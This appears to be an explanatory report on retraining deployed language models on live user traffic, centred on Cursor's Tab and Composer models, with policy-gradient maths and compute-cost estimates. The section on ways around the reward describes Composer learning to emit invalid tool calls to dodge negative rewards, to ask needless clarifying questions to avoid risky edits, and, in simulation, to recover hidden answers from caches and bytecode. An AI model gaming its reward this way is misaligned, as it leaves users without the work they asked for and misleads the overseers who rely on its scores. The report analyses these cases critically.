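# Continual training of frontier AI models on production traffic: engineering cost and feasibility

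## What continual training means and how deployed models are updated

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how likely each possible next piece of text (a token) is, given the text so far. Continual training on production traffic means repeatedly adjusting those weights while the model is in service, using users' requests, the model's replies and what the users do next.

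Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, usually finish training a model before they deploy it. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, usually by imitation of example answers followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good attempts. The developer then freezes the weights, tests the frozen model and copies it to the serving fleet, the machines that run the model for users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), stresses freezing because it ensures that users get the same model that testers examined. The developer later trains again offline and releases a new version;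 *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the interval at weeks to months.

### What stays fixed during a conversation

A deployed model can appear to learn without any change to its weights. If a programmer tells a coding assistant that her team never uses a certain library, the assistant complies for the rest of the session and may comply next week too. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a memory feature stores such facts in a separate database, which the model can consult much as it would read an attached file. Document retrieval works the same way, with software finding a relevant page and adding its text to the model's input. Praise during a chat doesn't change the weights either, although the developer may keep the conversation and train the next version on it.

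Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $y$ for input $x$. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of supplying a fact $f$. Putting the fact in the prompt keeps the original weights $\theta_0$ but lengthens the input, giving $\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid f \oplus x)$, where $\oplus$ joins two texts. A weight update leaves the input as $x$ and changes the weights to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. If identical input, including every hidden note, now yields different output probabilities, the weights have been updated. A low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights on top of a frozen base model, counts as a weight update by this test.

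Mistakes are also much harder to correct in a network's weights than in notes. An operator can delete a bad note, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one bad lesson from the weights. The usual remedy is to roll the whole fleet back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), which also discards the good lessons learned since then.

### Periodic refresh, short-cycle retraining and online learning

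The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates its argument with an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, which will serve here as well.

Under periodic refresh, CodeBot's developer logs accepted and rejected suggestions for some months, trains a second version on a selection of them, tests it and releases it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case outside coding, in which Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger went through eight public versions between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. For each version, the team filtered user traffic, had annotators compare replies, trained new scoring models and then a new chat model, and ran a seven-day trial on randomly chosen users. The team started from an existing Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. A periodic refresh therefore avoids repeating pre-training, but the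 developer still has to wait for the annotators and the user trial.

Short-cycle retraining shortens those waits. CodeBot's developer collects a morning's interactions, turns user reactions directly into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs an automated test suite and has the new checkpoint in service by the evening. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, works this way. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that deploying a checkpoint of the company's code-completion model and collecting the next data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that a full cycle for its coding agent takes about five hours. Training still happens in batches, and each candidate checkpoint is still fixed at some point before release, when a test can stop it from being deployed.

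Online learning in the strict sense removes that moment. When a user rejects CodeBot's edit, the weights change, and the next user's request goes to the changed model. There is no batch or release, so testing has to run alongside the service or after the update. Research systems come close to this. *CLaaS* (2026) trains a LoRA adapter on interactions gathered during deployment and loads it into the running server, but it also stores past interactions for reuse, so an update doesn't come from one interaction alone. The "sleep framework" that Google Research described in October 2026 is further from online learning because it updates the model in scheduled batches. According to Search Engine Journal, in *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model stops taking input during each update and moves what it picked up in use into long-term weights.

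The word "online" causes confusion. Jain calls Cursor's method online reinforcement learning, and Nie and colleagues use the same phrase for a training stage that Meta runs entirely away from users. In both cases, "online" means that the model being trained generates its own training examples, not that its weights change with every interaction.

### One reinforcement learning step

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for language models as a loop. The training system collects the model's attempts at tasks, scores them and updates the weights. The updated model then makes the next attempts, and the system evaluates a checkpoint from time to time. The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete attempt is called a rollout.

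The aim is to raise the average reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x d(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y),$$

where $d(x)$ is the share of request $x$ in the traffic and $R(x,y)$ the score of output $y$. Nobody can differentiate a user's reaction with respect to the weights. The policy-gradient theorem gets around this:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_x d(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

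The gradient of the log-probability of an output $y$ is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more likely. Each training step samples an output, assigns it a reward, and adds the gradient to the weights, multiplied by the reward and a small learning rate $\eta$. A positive reward makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. For text, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, and the basic method applies the same reward to every token in an answer.

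A toy example shows how the averaging works. CodeBot must choose between two repairs for a failing test. Repair A fixes the cause and earns a reward of 1, while repair B hides the symptom and earns 0.5. The probability of choosing A is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is an adjustable number. The log-probability gradients are $1-p$ for A and $-p$ for B. If $p$ is 0.2, the average update is $0.2 \times 1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \times (-0.2) = 0.08$. Because this is positive, A becomes more likely, even though B also earns a positive reward and CodeBot chooses it four times as often.

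The score can come from a program that runs the tests, from the user who keeps or deletes the edit, or from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how good people would judge an output. Any of these can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sun and Kazakov in which the reward favoured answers containing names retrieved from a database, so the policy could earn it by making one lookup, copying a name and stopping there.

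### On-policy data, and what happens as data age

Both formulas weight each output by its probability under $\pi_\theta$, so the samples have to come from the model with its current weights. Such samples are called on-policy. Each update changes the weights, so samples drawn before it are, strictly speaking, off-policy.

Back to CodeBot. Suppose training has raised $p$ to 0.5, but the log still holds choices made when $p$ was 0.2. The correct update is now $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-0.5) = 0.125$. Fed with the old log, the same recipe gives $0.2 \times 1 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.1$. The sign has flipped, and training pushes towards the worse repair simply because the old log is full of it. (Practical methods subtract an average reward first. That rescues a choice between two options, but with three or more the error can come back.)

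The textbook correction multiplies each sample by an importance weight, the probability of the output under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Here A gets $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ and B gets $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, and the average returns to 0.125. The trouble is that for a long answer this ratio is a product over all tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become just 1 per cent more likely, the weight is about 21,000. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track the damage with the effective sample size,

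$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the batch size when all weights $w_i$ are equal. Take eight samples, one with weight 10 and seven with weight 0.5: the ESS is about 1.8, so one lucky or unlucky user more or less decides the update. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with data ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed, the policy lurched away from the one that had produced the data, and reward and accuracy fell abruptly, although the team had capped the largest weights.

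Developers deliberately train on some stale data, because waiting for the slowest rollout leaves expensive machines idle. In the same work, shrinking the learning rate when the effective sample size dropped kept training stable with data as much as 128 updates old. With data two updates old, this correction also matched the accuracy of fully on-policy training on a long tool-use task, in about 42 hours instead of 105. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and were trained with automatic scoring, which is a much cleaner signal than user behaviour.

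Training data becomes stale as the model's weights move away from those that produced it, so a week-old conversation is still fresh if the model hasn't been trained since. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number $S$ of updates between refreshes of the data-producing policy, using a common algorithm without staleness corrections. In models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly as $1/S$, so doubling the interval meant roughly halving the learning rate. The paper counts a run as stable if it survives its planned length, but a lower learning rate sometimes only postponed the collapse. The result is therefore weak assurance for a service that trains indefinitely.

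In laboratory training, a developer gets fresh samples by sending the new weights to a few machines that generate rollouts. Jain points out that when the samples must come from users, the developer can get fresh ones only by deploying the new weights to users. This is the main technical reason for releasing a checkpoint every few hours, apart from any wish to give users a better model sooner.

User requests become outdated, as model replies do, because what a user types on the tenth turn depends on the nine replies before it. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting checkpoint separately on prompts from the latest model's traffic and prompts from earlier models' traffic. Although both runs generated new replies, the model trained on the recent prompts had 10.6 per cent more depth of engagement and 1.6 per cent more breadth than the other in a user trial.

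Even current weights can produce slightly off-policy data, because serving software and training software often compute with different numerical precision. Zhang and colleagues report that in one large model, MiniMax-M1, the resulting mismatch in probabilities stopped the reward from rising until engineers computed the output layer at higher precision. A developer training on live traffic would want to log the probabilities that the serving fleet computed.

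### Where the time goes

Update latency is the time between a model's action and the deployment of weights trained on it:

$$L = t_{\text{feedback}} + t_{\text{training}} + t_{\text{testing}} + t_{\text{rollout}}.$$

The first term depends on the user. A programmer accepts or ignores a one-line completion within seconds, but it may take days to learn whether a larger edit survives in the codebase, and faster chips do not shorten that wait. Training time covers filtering the log, computing rewards and running the updates. Testing ranges from an automated suite to a trial on people. Meta spends a week on one comparison, and a service that releases every five hours would go through more than thirty checkpoints in that time. The last term is the time it takes to copy new weights to every machine in the fleet while the old checkpoint still serves requests.

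Latency can also be measured by the number of replies the model sends before the first correction takes effect. At a million requests an hour, a latency of five hours means five million replies. A developer can release more often than once per $L$ by overlapping the stages, collecting one batch while the previous one trains, but the training data then lag the model by at least one checkpoint.

Feasibility at frontier scale depends on four costs: computation, infrastructure, reward quality and testing. The fleet already generates replies in serving users, so the extra computation is for scoring them and making gradient updates. Infrastructure includes the pipelines that carry feedback in and weights out, and the means to reverse a bad release. Reward quality is harder to obtain. Gradient Flow, in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, guesses that routine weight updates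 will first take hold in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback, a description that fits code completion better than general conversation. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats testing as the limiting cost, ahead of GPU time, because every benchmark report, safety review and integration test refers to one particular set of weights.

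## Cursor's code completion and coding agent, retrained every few hours

Cursor has retrained two models on live traffic. Tab, its code-completion model, suggests a programmer's next edit as she types. Composer, its coding agent, carries out requests written in ordinary language by reading files, editing them and running commands. Nearly all the published numbers on both models come from Cursor's own staff.

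### Tab and the 25 per cent threshold

Tab runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor. In September 2025, Jain said it received more than 400 million requests a day. At that rate, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in the 1.5 to 2 hours between training steps.

Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer wrong suggestions, because they break a programmer's concentration. Even a very good model often can't know what the programmer will do next, and in those cases it should suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a separate filter to decide when to hold back suggestions. Jain cites Parth Thakkar's 2022 finding that Copilot computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score fell below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back suggestions that users were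 unlikely to accept.

The published reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Showing the suggestion therefore has a higher average reward than showing nothing only when $p$ is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a one-in-ten chance is worth -0.15, so training makes Tab less likely to show it, while one with a six-in-ten chance is worth 0.35. Rewards of $1-\tau$ and $-\tau$ give an average of $p-\tau$, so a developer can set any threshold $\tau$ by changing the two rewards. Jain adds that Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, because it accounts for the size of a suggestion and Tab's ability to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

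Showing no suggestion earns a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to the update in the basic policy-gradient formula. It also produces no data on whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. If Tab starts showing too few suggestions, it can recover only because it chooses its outputs partly at random, so it still occasionally shows a doubtful one.

Jain reports that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28 per cent higher accept rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the gain came from Tab withholding bad ones. If users had accepted 30 per cent of the old model's suggestions (Cursor hasn't published the rate), they would have accepted 30 and rejected 70 out of every 100. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and users would accept about 30 and reject about 49.

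If a model dropped 21 per cent of its suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, and improved none of the others, its accept rate would rise by a factor of $1/0.79$, or about 27 per cent, which is almost all of the reported gain. Tab may still have become better at writing code, for instance by replacing some good suggestions with others or by making the accepted ones longer, but the headline figures can be almost entirely explained without this. Jain doesn't compare Tab with a separate filter like Copilot's, which might have achieved much of the same effect without live retraining of the main model.

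Tab is also tiny compared with frontier models. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, called it "a very small model" in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, and explained that it has to respond very fast. Evidence about larger models has to come from Composer.

### A five-hour cycle for the coding agent

Cursor trains Composer mainly on practice tasks in simulated copies of a programmer's working environment. Jackson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that these simulations reproduce the computer well but the user much less well. A second model can imitate the user, but its errors then carry over into training. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the model being trained can also sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and then use tricks that earn more reward there. Training on live traffic avoids both problems because the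 users and projects are real.

In each live cycle, Cursor's editor software records how users respond to Composer's work, and data pipelines carry these records to the training system. One cycle gathers billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint. The training system converts the users' responses into rewards, calculates an update and applies it to all the model's weights, which is more demanding than training a small adapter. Cursor then checks the new checkpoint for significant regressions with its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and collects the next batch of data from people using it.

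A five-hour cycle allows four or five checkpoints a day. Jackson and colleagues want the data to be fully or almost fully on-policy, and they warn that stale data would make it easier to optimise a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, they find the training signal noisy and need large batches to make progress.

Part of that noise comes from having only one answer to each real user's request, with no other attempts to compare it to. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on simulated problems, in which the model attempts each problem several times and the training system compares the attempts.

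With one attempt per request, a success may mean that the agent did well or that the user asked for something easy. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent chance. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the variance of the reward is 0.25. Of that, 0.16 comes from the difference between easy and hard requests, and only 0.09 from variation between attempts at the same request. Comparing several attempts at the same request removes the 0.16. A developer with only one attempt per request can instead train another model to predict how hard each request is and correct for it, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor does.

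Live training is also slower than simulated training. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the model for Cursor during simulated training, told Sequoia Capital that one training step takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 20 to 60 such steps fit into one live cycle. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates they make per live cycle, but they want to stay on-policy, which allows only a few, so each update has to improve the model more.

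### What the user test measured

Cursor ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the outcomes. For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report that the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28 per cent more, that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and that latency fell by 10.3 per cent. (Latency here is the user's wait for the agent, and has nothing to do with how fast new weights reach her.)

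Cursor doesn't report confidence intervals, the batch size or the cost. It also doesn't state how many people took part in the test, how long it lasted or how many training cycles separated the versions. It is unclear how long an edit had to survive to count as persisting.

Chance is probably not the main worry, because a company that collects billions of tokens in five hours can run a large test. Suppose that 70 per cent of edits normally persist and that the improvement is relative, so that the rate rises to about 71.6 per cent. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, a test would need roughly 13,000 edits in each group if every edit were independent. It would need more in practice, because edits by one programmer on one project are not independent.

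Selection is harder to rule out, because an agent can raise the share of its edits that survive by attempting only safe ones, much as Tab raised its accept rate by showing fewer suggestions. The results table doesn't include the number of edits, so readers can't check whether this happened. The fall in dissatisfied messages is evidence against selection, since programmers would presumably complain if their agent kept avoiding work. However, faster replies alone might explain some of that fall. Together, the three results make a modest improvement likely, but they don't show how much of it came from better code.

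### Two ways around the reward

The worry about safe edits is more than hypothetical, because live training taught Composer to avoid both failed tasks and risky edits.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to output a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format that other software carries out. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor originally discarded training examples with an invalid call, so Composer never received a negative reward for them. As a result, it learned to output invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

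Suppose success has a reward of 1 and failure has a reward of -1. On a task with a 20 per cent chance of success, an honest attempt has an average reward of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. A broken call is discarded and contributes nothing to the update, just as if its reward had been 0, which is higher than the average for an honest attempt. The model doesn't need to intend anything for this arithmetic to hold, although Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate. Training lowers the probability of the failed attempts, and some of that probability shifts to broken calls, the one kind of output that training never pushes down.

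Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the engineers found it.

Tab's reward has the same structure, with a zero for making no suggestion. Cursor set that zero on purpose, so that Tab would make no suggestion when one was unlikely to be accepted. Composer's zero came from a filtering rule that somebody had probably written to tidy the data.

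In the other hack, Composer learned to ask the user clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This fault is harder to recognise because a question is sometimes the right response, such as when a programmer asks for "a faster login" and the project contains two login systems. A well-designed reward would discourage further questions once the request was clear, but because of a quirk in Cursor's reward, the incentive to ask never reversed.

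Unchecked, the habit would have made the editing rate fall steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the habit through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. They haven't published either version of the function.

### Whether live users make hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since the model can exploit a flaw anywhere between the recording of a user's action and the final reward. They argue that hacking is also harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in simulation simply gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and are less forgiving. In their view, each attempted hack therefore helps reveal a flaw in the training system.

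The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues say themselves. Reward hacking happens when it doesn't. Neither example shows users exposing a hack. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but their displeasure could not affect training while Cursor was discarding those examples. Engineers noticed the clarifying questions because they were monitoring behaviour, and Jackson and colleagues mention no user complaints.

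Engineers catch hacks in simulation in much the same way. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes practice tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it, with the project's tests as the reward. In one case the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor found both shortcuts with automated monitoring tools. Hacks can therefore be detected in simulation too, but in both settings somebody has to check the model's behavior as well as its score.

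The claim is partly right. Recovering a lost function signature from a cache would be resourceful in a real project, and it counts as cheating only because Cursor had hidden the answer to create an exercise. Live requests contain no hidden answers, so training on them removes the hacks that exploit an artificial task. Flaws in measurement remain, and both of Composer's live hacks exploited such flaws.

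Users also penalize only the problems they notice. If an edit contains a bug that appears after six weeks, the edit will stay in the codebase and the programmer may well be happy with it, so a reward based on persistence and satisfaction would count it as a success. Live users are therefore a useful check on failures that appear soon and that the pipeline records properly, but a weak check on other failures. They also have to put up with the bad behaviour until an engineer fixes the reward.

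### Why the automatic model selector helps

Cursor deployed these checkpoints behind Auto, a setting in which its software chooses the model for each request. Auto users have already left that choice to Cursor, so a switch from one Composer checkpoint to the next is another change of the kind they have accepted. A programmer who picks a model by name expects its behavior to stay the same, and her company may have tested its own tools against that model.

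The selector also makes testing convenient, because Cursor can send part of the Auto traffic to a new checkpoint and the rest to the old one, compare the results and redirect requests if the new one does badly. Cursor has similar freedom with Tab, because users receive whichever completion model is the current default.

The selector can also bias the training data. If it tends to send Composer routine requests and difficult ones to other models, the live batches will contain mostly routine work, and Composer will improve mostly at that. In the notation of the previous section, the selector helps to determine $d(x)$, the mix of requests in the training objective. Cursor hasn't described how Auto divides the traffic. A laboratory that sells businesses access to a model by name would find such frequent updates harder, since those customers often want a fixed version and may object to the changes.

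### Longer tasks delay the verdict

Most interactions with Composer were still short in March 2026, and Jackson and colleagues report that feedback usually arrived within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect agents to work more in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

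Long tasks fit badly into a five-hour cycle. If an agent spends eight hours moving a project to a new database, Cursor will have replaced the checkpoint the agent started with before the programmer sees the result. Cursor would then have to train on somewhat stale data or deploy less often. Long tasks also produce less feedback. A programmer who asks for twenty small changes in a day can react to each one, but a programmer who delegates the whole day's work reacts only once. This is a problem because training already requires large batches of feedback.

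A single verdict on a long task also says little about which decision was right or wrong. Cursor worked on this problem, known as credit assignment, in training Composer 2.5. Suppose that the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls. That mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor's method goes back to the point of the mistake and adds a hint $h$, such as a list of the available tools, to the context $x$. The hint changes the model's output probabilities, and training moves the probabilities without the hint,

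$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \quad \text{towards those with it,} \quad \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h \oplus x).$$

The model with the hint acts as teacher to the same model without it, for that one turn. Cursor says it used the method on behaviours from coding style to communication, alongside the ordinary reward for the whole attempt. It hasn't reported using the method on live traffic. The method would suit live logs in that it can draw a precise correction from a single recorded mistake, but someone or something has to write the hint. It also doesn't make the user's own verdict arrive any sooner.

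### What Cursor has trained since March 2026

Composer 2 came out in the same month as Jackson and colleagues' account of the live loop. *Composer 2 Technical Report* says the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor first continued pre-training on a large body of text that was mostly code, then ran reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions.

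To simulate real use, Cursor keeps a separate copy of its production back end for training, so that the tools behave as they do for customers. Each practice environment is a virtual machine that can run a full development setup, including a browser, and one cluster manages hundreds of thousands of them. Cursor needs none of this infrastructure to create tasks when it trains on live traffic, because users bring their own computers and projects.

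Simulation also forces the developer to write down what users want. Composer 2's training included rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. When the model began to put long stretches of reasoning into code comments, or to use the terminal and no other tool, Cursor could add further rewards. It even had a formula for impatience. If $x$ measures the effort spent on a task, counting tokens, tool calls and turns, the penalty is

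$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $k$ and $q$ control the curve. Each additional unit of effort costs $(1+kx)^{-q}$. With illustrative values of $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, the first unit costs about ten times as much as the hundredth. The model thus learns to be quick with easy requests, where users feel every extra step, and to take its time over hard ones. In the live loop, users' reactions can supply some of this information without a formula.

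On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 per cent, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The report attributes Composer 2's gain over Kimi to continued pre-training and reinforcement learning, and the reinforcement learning it describes took place in simulation. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2.28 per cent increase in persistent edits reported for live training, but the sizes of the gains suggest that live training adjusted a model whose main abilities came from other training.

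Later releases also rely on simulation. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2 and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor used 85 per cent of the computing budget for its own additional training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Cursor's Lee Robinson had said that about a quarter of the computation for Composer 2 came from the base model, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Neither figure separates live training from simulated training.

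Cursor then moved to larger models with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. That is production traffic, but the company used it to train a new release, much as in a periodic refresh. The reinforcement learning took place in environments that groups of AI agents had built and tested.

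For Grok 4.6, in August, the company used Grok 4.5 to regenerate the example answers for fine-tuning, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). It then used reinforcement learning on agentic tasks in areas such as web development and computer-aided design, according to The Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With Focus On Agentic AI*. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a still larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted towards problems that take many hours.

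Cursor's announcements of Composer 2.5, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 don't mention the five-hour loop, so it is unconfirmed whether the loop still runs. The omission is only weak evidence that it has stopped, because the Composer 2 report also concentrates on simulated training, and it appeared in the same month that Jackson and colleagues described live retraining in the present tense. Cursor also said in July that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size, so it still has a suitable model for the loop. But there is no public result for live training on any version after Composer 1.5.

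### How close this comes to frontier scale

Cursor hasn't disclosed the size of Composer 1.5, the only version of the agent with published results from live training. AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 conference talk describe Composer as a large mixture-of-experts model spread across thousands of GPUs, but give no parameter count. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. If Cursor used the same live training on Composer 2 or 2.5, it has retrained a trillion-parameter model on user reactions every few hours, but nobody at Cursor has said in print that it did. Composer 1.5 may also differ in size from the later models.

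The largest frontier models may also have more than a trillion parameters. *Composer 2 Technical Report* says its model is probably smaller than proprietary models of similar ability, and Cursor puts Grok 4.5 and Composer 2.5 in different weight classes. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor had tens of thousands of GPUs, while the big laboratories had millions. His team was so short of machines that it borrowed some that normally served Composer 1.5, at hours when few people were using it, to generate practice attempts for Composer 2.

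Composer 2 reached the frontier of its day in coding, scoring 61.3 per cent on CursorBench, compared with 58.2 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. However, Cursor wrote that benchmark, and later found that an earlier snapshot of its own codebase had accidentally been included in Grok 4.5's training data, giving that model an advantage of unknown size. The live training loop runs a similar risk, because Cursor uses CursorBench to help decide whether a checkpoint is safe to deploy, and the benchmark comes from the coding sessions of engineers who use the product themselves.

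Cursor's experience is good evidence that a company can regularly run the whole cycle in production, updating every weight and serving real customers. But the evidence covers only coding, where users quickly show whether they kept the result, and the model's size is unknown. A general assistant at the largest scale would have a bigger model to update and a much vaguer signal to learn from.

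## What the computation would cost for a trillion-parameter model

The computation needed per token, for both training and serving, grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. A developer can therefore express the extra cost of continual training as a share of the serving bill without knowing the model's size.

### The overhead formula

To read or write one token, a model multiplies each weight it uses by a number and adds the product to a running total. These two operations per weight mean that serving a token takes about $2N$ operations, where $N$ is the number of active parameters. Training starts with the same forward pass, then works backward through the network to compute how the loss depends on each layer's input (another $2N$) and on each weight (another $2N$), for a total of about $6N$ operations per token.

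Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they do only part of the arithmetic they are capable of. Let $P$ be a chip's peak speed, and let $u_s$ and $u_t$ be the fractions of it that do useful work in serving and in training. If a service handles $T$ tokens and the developer trains on a fraction $f$ of them, the chip time for training, divided by the chip time for serving, is

$$\frac{6NfT/(u_t P)}{2NT/(u_s P)} = 3f\,\frac{u_s}{u_t}.$$

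Laboratories rarely publish their utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and fine-tuning. They assume less for reinforcement learning because it involves so much text generation, but the range they give is 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix.

If serving runs at 10 per cent utilisation and the weight updates at 40 per cent, the overhead is $0.75f$, so training on 1 per cent of the traffic adds 0.75 per cent to the serving bill. These assumptions are rather favourable to training. With serving at 20 per cent and training at 15, the overhead is $4f$. With 5 and 35 per cent, it is about $0.43f$. The formula therefore gives the overhead only to within a factor of ten.

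### Why generating text leaves chips idle

A model writes a reply one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every token, the hardware must fetch all the active weights from memory. At two bytes each, 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so fetching them takes 19 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.065 milliseconds at peak speed. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be busy about 0.3 per cent of the time. Spreading the model over many chips speeds up both the fetching and the arithmetic, so the proportion stays the same.

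Serving software gets around this by fetching a weight once and applying it to many users' tokens together. Processing about 300 tokens at a time would keep the arithmetic units as busy as the memory. A mixture-of-experts model makes this harder, because each token uses only about 3 per cent of the weights and different tokens use different ones. The system would have to process nearly 10,000 tokens at once to apply the average weight to 300 of them. Batches that large would also make users wait longer for each token, and the hardware would still have to fetch each conversation's stored intermediate results separately.

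Training doesn't have this problem, because the text already exists and the hardware can process thousands of its tokens in parallel. The same is true of reading a prompt, and prices are consistent with this, since Google and Cursor both charge five times as much for output as for input. Google charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Neon, according to NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens*. Cursor charges $0.50 and $2.50 for Composer 2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. These prices include a profit margin, so they are only a rough guide to costs.

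### One cycle at Composer's size

Composer 2.5 can serve as a worked example because its size is published. Cursor says only that one live cycle gathers billions of tokens, so the example assumes 5 billion.

Rental prices have risen quickly. An hour on an H100 cost just under 2 dollars in January 2026 and close to 3 dollars in August, according to Silicon Data figures cited in the Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from 3.85 to 4.50 dollars an hour on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

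| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 32 billion | Sourced: *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* |
| Tokens in the cycle | 5 billion | Assumed |
| Operations ($6 \times 32 \times 10^9 \times 5 \times 10^9$) | $9.6 \times 10^{20}$ | Arithmetic |
| Useful operations per second on one H100 | $4 \times 10^{14}$ | Assumed: about 40 per cent of peak |
| Chip time | 2.4 million seconds, or about 670 GPU-hours | Arithmetic |
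| Price of a GPU-hour | 4.50 dollars | Sourced: Asianet Newsable |
| Cost of the cycle | about 3,000 dollars | Arithmetic |
| Cost per million tokens | 0.60 dollars | Arithmetic |

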